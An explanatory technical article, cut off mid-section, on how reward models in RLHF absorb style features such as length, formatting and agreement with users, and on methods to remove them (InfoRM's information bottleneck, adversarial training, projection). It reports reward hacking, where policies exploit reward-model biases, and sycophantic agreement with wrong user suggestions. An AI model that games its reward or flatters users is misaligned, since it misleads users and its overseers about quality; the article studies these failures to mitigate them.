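# Removing style information from the hidden states of reward models: information bottlenecks, adversaries and projections

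## How a reward model scores text and how style features get in

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how highly people would rate the answer. Developers of chat assistants use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to fit a language model to human preferences. They first train a pretrained language model on example answers that people wrote, which produces the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. They then show annotators two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train a reward model on many thousands of these choices. Finally, the SFT model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model, now called the *policy*, so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

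Annotators' choices reflect more than quality. Thorough answers tend to be long, careful answers often have headings and bullet points, and people like to be told they are right. A reward model trained on these choices learns to reward length, formatting and agreement along with quality, and the policy then learns to produce them. Such surface properties, which help predict human choices but are not themselves quality, are called *style features*. Some researchers try to reduce their influence by changing the preference data or correcting the final score. Others remove the style information from the vector that the reward model uses to compute the score.

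### From a preference pair to a score

Developers usually build the reward model out of the SFT model itself. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each token, layer after layer. A language model uses the last layer's vectors to predict the next token. To make a reward model, developers take that output away and attach a *reward head*, usually a single linear layer, to the vector at the last token of the answer. This vector is the *hidden state*. With $h$ for the hidden state, the score is

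$$r = w \cdot h + b,$$

where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ belong to the head. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard recipe discards the outputs at all other tokens, both in training and in use. So whatever the network has computed about a 500-word answer reaches the score through one vector, which makes that vector a natural place to intervene.

Annotators supply a winner and no number. The bridge from winners to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives the training loss from it in a few steps. Give each answer $i$ a positive strength $p_i$, and suppose that it beats answer $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, so that the score $r_i$ can be any real number, and divide top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$:

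$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training maximizes the probability of the choices that annotators actually made, which amounts to minimizing the average over all pairs of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the two scores are swapped, the probability drops to 0.31 and the loss rises to 1.17. The slope of the loss is also steeper (0.69 instead of 0.31), so the wrongly ranked pair has more than twice the effect on the model's weights. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, because both depend only on the difference between the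 scores.

The loss depends on two scores and which text won. If winners and losers tend to differ along some direction in the hidden state, gradient descent puts weight on that direction, whatever it encodes.

### Why length earns weight

Annotators can follow their instructions exactly and still produce data that favors longer answers. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that guidelines ask for the more informative answer, and more detailed answers usually have more words. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that the chosen answer was longer in 58% of test pairs in a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic.

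That is a modest tilt, but the Bradley-Terry loss turns it into a steady pull. Take an imaginary reward model that can detect which answer is longer and nothing else, and let it score the longer answer higher by $\Delta$. Its average loss is

$$-0.58 \log \sigma(\Delta) - 0.42 \log \sigma(-\Delta).$$

At $\Delta = 0$ the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693, the same as giving each response a 50% chance of being preferred. The minimum is at $\Delta = \log(0.58/0.42) \approx 0.32$, where the loss is about 0.680. Training therefore gives the longer response a bonus of about 0.32. This lowers the loss by only 0.013, but the gradient pushes in the same direction in batch after batch. A real model can also use the content, and it gives weight to length wherever length predicts choices that the rest of the hidden state does not.

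Style probably affects scores most when the reward model cannot judge the content, and one result fits this expectation. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five reward models score a right answer to a school maths problem above a wrong one. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the right answers averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. After a language model padded the right answers to an average of 477 words, the same reward model usually scored them higher.

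More data of the same kind will not necessarily fix this. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), an overlapping group, stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions explain the same comparisons, and that a larger sample does not reduce this ambiguity. Not all of the 58% is error, either. Zhao and colleagues concede that people may really want detail, and that users sometimes ask for a long answer. A method that removes all length information from the hidden state will probably remove some information about quality too.

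### How much style reward models absorb

Zhao and colleagues split their test pairs by whether annotators had chosen the longer or the shorter answer. A standard reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the annotators on 80.7% of pairs where they chose the longer answer and 56.9% where they chose the shorter. For Gemma2-9B the figures were 80.9% and 47.6%, the second of which is below chance. Reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases dipped, so a correction that assumes a linear relation will miss part of the effect.

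Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite answers at different lengths while keeping their meaning, and counted how often a reward model reversed its ranking. In 47.4% of 49,861 pairs, more than half of the rewrites reversed it. The figure is probably higher than for a random sample, because they kept only pairs whose preferred answer was longer and in a different length band from the other answer.

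Formatting gets in the same way, from a weaker pattern in the data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from different models. They found bold text in 7.6% of preferred answers and 4.5% of the others, and lists in 38.8% and 31.7%. For an injection experiment, they deleted every answer with the pattern in question from a preference dataset, trained a reward model on the remainder, and repeated the training with small numbers of biased pairs added. The two answers in each biased pair differed only in formatting, and the formatted one was marked as the winner. The table shows how often the resulting reward model scored a formatted answer above the same answer without the formatting, where 50% would be neutral.

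| Biased pairs added | Win rate of bold text | Win rate of lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is about 500 pairs or fewer. Each win rate comes from 200 test pairs and could be off by several points, but the jumps are much larger. The training data for the first row contained no bold text, so the 57.5% preference presumably came from the underlying pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues then trained policies against the biased reward models, and the policies used more bold text and lists than the models they started from. The effect was strongest with algorithms that keep generating and scoring new answers.

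Developers have since curated their training data to reduce length bias, and some have overcorrected. Several newer reward models tested by Fein and colleagues penalize long answers, to the point of scoring a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. The bias toward agreeing with the user also persists. All five models favored answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion on 24% to 63% of the questions they got right without the suggestion.

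### Overoptimization

A reward model's bias toward bold text does limited harm when the model only ranks a fixed set of answers, but training pushes a policy toward whatever scores well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgement is expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in its place. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels, optimized answers against those smaller models, and tracked both scores. The learned reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell. *Overoptimization* is the stage at which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Many papers call it reward hacking.

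The horizontal axis of that picture is the distance that the policy has travelled from its starting point, and the usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

In words: draw outcomes from $p$, ask of each how much likelier it is under $p$ than under $q$, and average the logarithms of those ratios. The result is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy to the optimized one. For best-of-$n$ sampling, in which one generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward follows

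$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its data. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and everything beyond that point is overoptimization. For reinforcement learning the last term becomes $\beta \log d$. Best-of-$n$ with $n = 1000$ corresponds to a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

How far a policy can safely be optimized against a reward model depends only weakly on how many comparisons the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove for a simplified setting with independent Gaussian rewards that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly like $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. The useful budget therefore grows with $\log M$, and doubling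 the data adds only about 0.7 nats. In their experiments, with $M$ from 600 to 300,000, the peak true reward closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted nearly as well, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for its exact form. With either form, collecting more comparisons makes optimization safer only slowly, which is part of the case for repairing the reward model's representation.

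### Measuring the style in a hidden state

Taking length out of a hidden state requires some measure of how much length is in it. Ordinary correlation will not do, since the dependence can be curved. The standard choice is *mutual information*, which Li and colleagues write as

$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x,y) \,\|\, p(x)\,p(y)\big).$$

Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, and it captures nonlinear as well as linear dependence. Equivalently, it compares how the variables occur together with how they would if they were unrelated. If the two answers come in random order, the reduction of 0.013 nats in the length-only example is the mutual information between which answer is longer and which answer wins.

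The data processing inequality explains the interest in the hidden state. Since the reward model computes the score from the hidden state, the score cannot carry more information about length than the hidden state does. Removing all length information from the hidden state therefore removes it from the score. A score with no length information can still come from a hidden state that contains plenty of it, because the reward head may ignore that information. In practice, nobody can compute mutual information exactly for vectors with thousands of entries, so the methods rely on bounds and proxies.

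### Four approaches and three disputes

Methods differ in what they remove from the hidden state and when. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) present InfoRM, a model with a bottleneck between hidden state and score that penalizes information that does not help predict the annotators' choices. This method does not require a list of unwanted features. Li and colleagues label an attribute such as length in the training data and train the hidden state so that an auxiliary network cannot recover it, an idea close to adversarial training. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the representation into one part that feeds the score and another that is meant to collect what has no bearing on preference. Fein and colleagues edit the hidden states of a finished reward model without retraining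 it, subtracting the component along a direction that they associate with an attribute such as length.

Researchers disagree about whether compression discards misleading features. Miao and colleagues hold that the bottleneck filters out spurious information. Li and colleagues object that general compression cannot guarantee this, because the objective has no term for the biased attribute. The 58% tilt shows that length does predict the labels, so a bottleneck that keeps whatever predicts the labels may keep length too.

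It is also unclear whether removed information stays out. Subtracting a direction removes what a linear readout can find, but a nonlinear reward head might still recover the rest. Fein and colleagues could not remove agreement with wrong suggestions by linear means without damaging agreement with right ones. The policy might also start exploiting another style feature. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to the reward during policy training, answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions.

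The remaining dispute is over whether InfoRM can detect reward hacking. Miao and colleagues report that reward-hacked answers are far from the SFT model's answers in InfoRM's compressed space, and they propose using this distance as an alarm for overoptimization. But an improving policy also moves away from the SFT model, so the alarm is useful only if it distinguishes improvement from reward hacking.

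## Compressing away what does not predict preferences

A developer can list style features such as length, headings and flattery in advance, but a policy may find one that is not on the list. An information bottleneck does not need such a list. The developer picks a target, here the annotators' choices, and trains the model to predict it while keeping as little information about the answers as possible.

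### Defining relevance by a target

The principle comes from Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*. They asked which details a compressed description can leave out. The existing theory needed a function that scores each kind of loss, and they objected that choosing this function already amounts to choosing the features. A transcript of a speech takes far fewer bits than the recording and keeps every word, which is fine for someone who wants the words and useless for someone who wants to identify the speaker. Their solution was to name a second variable $Y$ and to define the relevant information in a signal $X$ as the information that $X$ gives about $Y$. The best code $S$ then minimizes

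$$I(S;X) - \beta\, I(S;Y).$$

At $\beta = 0$ the best code maps every signal to the same point, and as $\beta$ grows the code becomes more detailed. Later papers multiply the other term, $I(S;X)$, by $\beta$ instead, so a large $\beta$ now means strong compression.

In a reward model, $X$ is a pair of answers in random order, $Y$ is the annotator's choice, and $S$ is the *latent code*, a short, noisy vector computed from the hidden state and used to compute the score. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built the first reward model of this kind in *InfoRM*, and the 2025 article extends that work. They argue that preference data is ambiguous, so a reward model can learn features that merely accompany the winning answers. Overoptimization follows when policy training moves the answers away from the training data and those features stop tracking quality.

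Earlier remedies, they argue, do not address this cause. Larger reward models and ensembles require a lot of compute. A *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the policy diverges from the SFT model, also limits useful changes. Length corrections address only one bias. A bottleneck is meant to address the cause itself, so that "only pertinent features that genuinely reflect human preferences are retained" in the latent code. Their example is length, which they count as irrelevant to preference even though the detail that comes with it is relevant.

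*Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) showed how to train a neural network with an information bottleneck. The method can find the irrelevant parts of the input automatically, whereas a fairness method that the paper compares it with requires the user to specify the sensitive parts. Alemi and colleagues also found that image classifiers with a bottleneck resist adversarial changes to the input better than ordinary ones, and they suggest that noise in the code makes it harder for small, idiosyncratic changes to get through. A policy trained by reinforcement learning is in effect searching for changes that raise the score, so one would hope for the same robustness in reward models, though images and chat answers are very different.

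Miao and colleagues also cite a theorem that bounds the expected gap between training loss and test loss. The bound rises with $I(X;S)$ and falls with the number of examples. The theorem supports compression as a guard against overfitting, but it assumes that test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. It therefore doesn't cover overoptimization, which occurs when the policy leaves that distribution.

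### From mutual information to a loss

Miao and colleagues maximize

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y).$$

The first term is the information the code carries about the annotator's choice. The second is a *conditional* mutual information, the information the code carries about the answers beyond what the choice reveals. Ian Fischer, who helped develop the variational bottleneck, had used the same conditional term in his Conditional Entropy Bottleneck in 2019, according to *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020), a comparison of such objectives.

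Alemi and colleagues explain that mutual information is tractable when the variables are all discrete or all jointly Gaussian, but is otherwise hard to compute. They therefore replace each mutual information term with a bound that a network can compute. Any error in these bounds lowers the objective, so training maximizes a lower bound on the true objective.

**Removing the condition.** The encoder sees the answers and never the label, so once $X$ is known, $Y$ adds nothing about $S$, and $I(S;Y \mid X) = 0$. The chain rule for mutual information splits the total in two ways:

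$$I(S;X) + I(S;Y \mid X) = I(S;Y) + I(S;X \mid Y).$$

With the zero put in, this rearranges to

$$I(X;S \mid Y) = I(X;S) - I(S;Y) \le I(X;S),$$

because mutual information is never negative. The plain $I(X;S)$ can therefore stand in for the conditional term, at the price of a slightly larger penalty.

How much larger? The gap is $I(S;Y)$, and a choice between two answers carries at most $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$ the objective moves by less than 0.07. The same equation also takes some of the mystery out of the conditional term. Substituted into the objective, it gives

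$$(1+\beta)\, I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S),$$

which is the ordinary bottleneck with $\beta/(1+\beta)$ in place of $\beta$, or 0.091 in place of 0.1. The conditional version looks more selective, since it appears to spare whatever bears on preference, but its best codes are those of the ordinary version at a slightly lower setting.

**Bounding the preference term.** $I(S;Y)$ equals $H(Y) - H(Y \mid S)$, the uncertainty about the choice before and after one sees the code. The second quantity depends on the true probability $p(y \mid s)$, which nobody knows, so a second network, the *decoder*, supplies an estimate $q(y \mid s)$. KL divergence is never negative, which means that on average $\log q$ cannot exceed $\log p$. Hence

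$$I(S;Y) \ge H(Y) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(y \mid s)].$$

$H(Y)$ depends only on the data, so it does not affect the optimization. For $q$, Miao and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, with scores that the decoder $g$ computes from the codes. Maximizing this bound therefore means minimizing the usual preference loss.

**Bounding the compression term.** $I(X;S)$ is the average KL divergence from $p(s)$, the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, to $p(s \mid x)$, the distribution of codes for one input. Computing $p(s)$ would mean averaging over every input. One picks a fixed distribution $r(s)$ instead, and the cost is explicit:

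$$\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(s \mid x) \,\|\, r(s)\big) = I(X;S) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(s) \,\|\, r(s)\big).$$

The penalty overstates the information by the divergence between the overall distribution of the codes and $r$. Miao and colleagues follow Alemi and colleagues in taking $r$ to be a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. Fischer did not fix his reference distribution in this way, and *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* suggests that this flexibility may explain why his results compared favorably with those of Alemi and colleagues.

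**A Gaussian encoder.** For each answer the encoder outputs a vector of means $\mu$ and a vector of standard deviations $\tau$, and the code has a Gaussian distribution with those parameters and no correlation between dimensions. The divergence from the standard Gaussian then has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\mu_k^2 + \tau_k^2 - 1 - \log \tau_k^2\right).$$

**Sampling.** The model has to draw a code at random, and gradients do not pass through a random draw. The *reparameterization trick* solves this. Draw a noise vector $\epsilon$ from a standard Gaussian, and set

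$$s = \mu + \tau \epsilon,$$

multiplying entry by entry. The randomness now comes from outside the network, and $s$ is an ordinary differentiable function of $\mu$ and $\tau$. Alemi and colleagues note that a single draw gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, and InfoRM uses one draw per answer.

With $w$ for the chosen answer and $l$ for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(g(s_w) - g(s_l)\big) + \beta\,\big(\mathrm{KL}_w + \mathrm{KL}_l\big).$$

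Each answer has its own code and noise, so there are two KL terms. If $\beta$ is near zero, training can shrink the noise until the code is almost deterministic, as Alemi and colleagues observed in their classifiers. The model is then close to an ordinary reward model with a narrow layer before the score.

### What one latent dimension costs

Take a single dimension of the code, and suppose that for some answer the encoder gives it mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. Its KL cost is

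$$\tfrac{1}{2}(4 + 0.25 - 1 + 1.39) \approx 2.3 \text{ nats},$$

or 0.23 after multiplication by $\beta = 0.1$. Unless that dimension lowers the preference loss by at least as much, training will push it back toward mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For comparison, a model that guesses has a loss of 0.69, so 0.23 is a third of everything there is to gain on a pair.

| Mean | Standard deviation | KL cost (nats) | Cost at β = 0.1 |
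|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.32 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 3.81 | 0.38 |

A dimension in the first row adds no penalty, but it is useless to the decoder, which receives only noise because every answer has the same distribution there. Moving the mean away from zero or reducing the noise adds to the penalty.

A predictive feature can still lower the loss by much more than the penalty it adds. Suppose a dimension has mean 1 for the answer that the annotator chose, mean −1 for the other, and standard deviation 1 for both. A draw from the first distribution exceeds a draw from the second 92% of the time, and the best decoder lowers the loss from 0.69 to about 0.19. This reduction of 0.50 outweighs the penalty of 0.10. With $\beta = 0.1$, each additional nat of information kept about the answers has to add at least 0.1 nats of information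 about the choice.

The exchange rate does not guarantee that a trained network ends up with the smallest sufficient code. Alemi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Error fell from 1.38% to 1.13% with a well-chosen $\beta$, but rose sharply once $\beta$ passed about 0.01, when the code no longer distinguished all ten digits. Distinguishing them takes 3.3 bits, but the best results came with codes that held between 10 and 100 bits according to the upper bound, so even a well-tuned bottleneck may let through much more information than the label needs.

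### The InfoRM architecture

InfoRM changes only the end of a standard reward model. A linear layer maps the hidden state to 256 numbers, which are the means and standard deviations of a 128-dimensional code. For Llama2-7B, whose hidden state has 4,096 entries, the code is 32 times smaller, even before noise is added. A small multilayer decoder replaces the linear reward head and turns the sampled code into a score. Training makes a single pass over the preference data, partly to limit overfitting.

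In 2024 Miao and colleagues tried codes of 32, 64 and 128 dimensions and $\beta$ values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The win rate on harmful prompts was highest at 128 dimensions and $\beta = 0.1$. These were the largest values they listed, so a longer code or heavier compression might do better still. The 2025 article adds a 256-dimension code, and $\beta = 0.1$ is again best.

### Simulations with a known ground truth

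Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM with Gao and colleagues' gold-model design, in which a large reward model replaces human judges. Their gold model was based on Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot built from Llama2-7B. The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models being tested had 70 million, 410 million or 1.4 billion parameters.

The data came from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for simulating this kind of training. They fine-tuned the policy on 10,000 demonstrations and had it write two answers to each of 20,000 instructions. The gold model ranked the pairs, and the smaller reward models learned from the rankings. In a second version, they flipped 25% of the rankings to imitate disagreement between annotators. Finally, they optimized the policy on another 20,000 instructions with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm.

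With the standard 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, the gold score fell late in training while the learned score kept rising, and flipped labels made this much worse. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, with or without flipped labels. InfoRM also helped more than enlarging the reward model did, and it improved further with size. When the policy's prompts came from Flan, a collection of language tasks outside the training distribution, the standard model's results deteriorated sharply while InfoRM's held roughly steady.

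They also tried a range of KL penalty coefficients on the standard reward model, with flipped labels. Raising the coefficient up to 0.001 made training more stable, but higher values held the policy back and lowered the final gold score. InfoRM did better than the penalized model at every value they tried. This is more informative than comparing against a single baseline, because it shows the penalty at its best as well as when it is too weak or too strong.

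Random flips, however, are close to the easiest label errors for a bottleneck to handle, because no feature of an answer predicts them. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the lowest average loss that any model can expect on new pairs is 0.56. A model can do better on the training pairs only by memorizing which labels are wrong, and a bottleneck penalizes that memorization. Annotators who lean toward long answers create a different problem, because length then predicts the labels on new pairs too. The gold model did not provide an independent check for style bias, because any style preferences it had counted as the truth.

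### Win rates in 2024

The more realistic tests had no gold model. Miao and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's public preference data, which has a helpful part and a harmless part, and optimized Vicuna-7B against them. For summarization, they used Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. GPT-4 then compared two policies' answers to the same prompt. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because AI judges can favor whichever answer comes first.

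The table gives the rounded percentages of comparisons that the policy trained with InfoRM won and lost. The rest were ties. The ensemble baseline averages the scores of several reward models and accounts for how much they disagree. WARM averages the weights of several reward models into a single model.

| Opponent of InfoRM | Anthropic-Helpful | Anthropic-Harmless | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
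| SFT model | 57–16 | 57–17 | 49–20 | 73–10 |
| Standard reward model | 55–12 | 54–13 | 45–24 | 70–12 |
| Standard with KL penalty | 49–20 | 44–11 | 39–26 | 69–10 |
| Ensemble | 43–24 | 49–16 | 37–25 | 61–11 |
| WARM | 41–26 | 49–12 | 30–29 | 63–18 |

InfoRM wins more often than it loses in every cell. Its margin over the standard reward model is large, but its margin over WARM on AlpacaFarm, 30.3 to 29.2, is practically a tie. InfoRM also combines with the other methods. On helpful prompts, a single InfoRM model beat an ordinary ensemble 43.1 to 23.8, and an ensemble of InfoRM models beat it 48.7 to 15.6. The single model's win matters because a developer who uses an ensemble has to train and run every member.

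The bottleneck made almost no difference to accuracy on held-out pairs from the training data, so its advantage in these comparisons arises during policy training.

### Four more models in 2025

The 2025 article repeats the comparison using Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, and adds PKU-SafeRLHF, a second set of harmful prompts. Policy training now uses equal numbers of helpful and harmful prompts. These are InfoRM's wins, ties and losses against the standard reward model, without and with a KL penalty.

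| Model and opponent | Anthropic-Helpful | AlpacaFarm | Anthropic-Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, standard | 58.5 / 27.6 / 13.9 | 55.1 / 29.3 / 15.6 | 63.6 / 28.8 / 7.6 | 65.1 / 27.7 / 7.2 |
| Llama2-7B, KL penalty | 64.4 / 25.7 / 9.9 | 45.2 / 34.9 / 19.9 | 34.9 / 36.7 / 28.4 | 39.6 / 35.8 / 24.6 |
| Mistral-7B, standard | 75.5 / 15.9 / 8.6 | 64.4 / 23.6 / 12.0 | 68.6 / 21.9 / 9.5 | 74.5 / 17.6 / 7.9 |
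| Mistral-7B, KL penalty | 70.5 / 20.4 / 9.1 | 61.5 / 25.1 / 13.4 | 37.6 / 29.5 / 32.9 | 39.6 / 28.4 / 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 71.1 / 15.5 / 13.4 | 70.6 / 17.6 / 11.8 | 69.7 / 24.4 / 5.9 | 73.3 / 21.6 / 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KL penalty | 62.1 / 23.2 / 14.7 | 44.8 / 35.7 / 19.5 | 29.7 / 32.5 / 37.8 | 31.5 / 33.0 / 35.5 |
| Llama3-8B, standard | 40.5 / 39.4 / 20.1 | 46.7 / 37.1 / 16.2 | 69.2 / 24.3 / 6.5 | 70.1 / 22.4 / 7.5 |
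| Llama3-8B, KL penalty | 63.1 / 24.8 / 12.1 | 56.4 / 33.0 / 10.6 | 25.1 / 47.6 / 27.3 | 24.0 / 48.9 / 27.1 |

InfoRM beats the unpenalized standard model in every comparison. It also wins more often than it loses in all 64 comparisons with WARM and three kinds of ensemble. These results suggest that the bottleneck has some effect.

The KL-penalized model is harder to beat. InfoRM clearly outperforms it on the two sets of ordinary requests. On the two sets of harmful requests, InfoRM leads with Llama2-7B and, narrowly, with Mistral-7B, but loses more often than it wins with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and report that, over the course of policy training, InfoRM stopped the late decline in win rates on helpful prompts but not entirely on harmful ones. To address the remaining decline, they add a latent-space penalty called IBL. On harmful prompts,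 then, the bottleneck alone did not remove the need to constrain the policy, although the simulations had suggested it would.

The 2024 table probably shows the easier setting. The later article includes a test with two helpful prompts for every harmful one, a mix that Miao and colleagues describe as having a lower risk of reward hacking. The win rates in that test match the 2024 figures to within 0.2 points, so these look like the same runs. When the share of harmful prompts rose to half, on a very similar model, InfoRM's lead over the KL penalty on Anthropic-Harmless shrank from 44–11 to 35–28, but its lead over WARM on helpful prompts grew from 41–26 to 61–12. Swings this large from a change in the prompt mix are a reason for caution about any single margin.

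### One judge, and baselines that need tuning

All of these win rates depend on GPT-4 as the judge. The AlpacaFarm comparisons used a version from late 2023, prompted to give the ranking that most people would give. Miao and colleagues sensibly chose the prompt that had agreed best with human judges in earlier work, but report that the win rates depend on how the prompt is structured. The prompt does not mention safety, although two of the four test sets in 2025 consist largely of harmful requests, where the judge may have to weigh a refusal against an answer.

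Any style bias in GPT-4's judgments would distort the comparison in a direction that is hard to guess. Policies trained with InfoRM write shorter answers than those trained with the standard model. If GPT-4 favors longer answers, the tables understate InfoRM's advantage, and if it penalizes rambling, some of the advantage reflects that bias. Human ratings of even a few hundred pairs would help to settle this.

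In 2024, Miao and colleagues tuned the baselines, which changed the results considerably. They tested the KL penalty at five strengths with one learning rate and at three learning rates with one strength. That covers seven of the fifteen combinations, so an untested one could still be stronger. InfoRM's win rate against the KL penalty on helpful prompts ranged from 49% to 64%, and the main table uses the setting at which the baseline did best against InfoRM. They also tried three learning rates for WARM, and InfoRM's win rate against it ranged from 41% to 54%. They appear to have tuned InfoRM's own settings on the same kind of GPT-4 comparison that they then report.

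The KL coefficient in the 2025 experiments was chosen by hand from eight values between 0.0001 and 1, and the results suggest that the choice was a compromise. With Llama3-8B on helpful prompts, InfoRM beats the penalized model 63 to 12 and the unpenalized one only 41 to 20, so the penalty seems to have made the baseline worse on ordinary requests while making it much better on harmful ones. A coefficient strong enough for harmful prompts may be too strong for the rest, and a developer who cared mainly about one kind of request would set it differently.

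It is also unclear how much chance affected the results. In the checklist attached to the conference version of *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues state that they used the same random seed for every experiment, because repeating runs of this size was too expensive, and that they report no measure of variance. Reinforcement learning runs with different seeds can give quite different results. A lead of 40 points on every model is unlikely to vanish in a repeat, but the five-point lead over the KL penalty on harmful prompts with Mistral-7B, or the eight-point deficit with Qwen2.5-7B, easily could.

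## Stripping out named style features with an adversary

A bottleneck may keep length because length helps to predict the preference labels. An *invariant representation* must not vary with some named feature, and *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) describes this as the main difference between the two. A developer who suspects that her reward model relies on length can train for invariance. She labels each training pair with which answer is longer, and penalizes the model whenever that label can be predicted from its hidden states. The penalty applies however well length predicts the preferred answer.

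The penalty must measure how much information the hidden states contain about the attribute, using a quantity that training can reduce. The usual measure is how well an *adversary*, a small second network, can predict the attribute from the hidden state.

### Gradient reversal

In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) wanted an image classifier that works on images from two sources. They had labels for one source, such as computer-generated digits, but not for the other, such as photographs of house numbers. In their network, a feature extractor turns an image into a vector, a label predictor names the digit from that vector, and a domain classifier predicts from the same vector which source the image came from. In a reward model, the counterparts are the transformer, the reward head and the adversary.

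Write $\theta_f$, $\theta_y$ and $\theta_d$ for the weights of the three parts. $L_y$ is the loss on the main task. $L_d$ is the adversary's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that it gives to the true attribute. Ganin and Lempitsky combine them as

$$E = L_y(\theta_f, \theta_y) - \lambda L_d(\theta_f, \theta_d).$$

The extractor and the predictor minimize $E$, and the adversary maximizes it. Since $L_d$ enters with a minus sign, the adversary is simply minimizing its own loss. The extractor has to make the main task easy and the adversary's task hard, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second aim counts. With learning rate $\mu$, the updates are

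$$\theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y - \mu \frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_y}, \qquad \theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \mu \frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_d}, \qquad \theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right).$$

Only the last one is unusual, because ordinary backpropagation would add the two gradients and the extractor would learn to help the adversary. Ganin and Lempitsky get the minus sign by putting a *gradient reversal layer* between the extractor and the adversary. The layer copies its input on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the backward pass. No real function does both, so the journal version, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), treats the layer as a "pseudo-function" with two incompatible definitions. It can still be implemented in deep learning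 software, and a single backward pass then trains all three parts.

Let $A$ be the attribute and $H$ the hidden state. The lowest average loss any adversary can reach is $H(A \mid H)$, the uncertainty about the attribute that remains after seeing the hidden state. Since $I(H;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid H)$ and the data fix $H(A)$, raising this minimum loss is the same as lowering the mutual information $I(H;A)$. With a perfect adversary, the extractor would therefore minimize $L_y + \lambda I(H;A)$.

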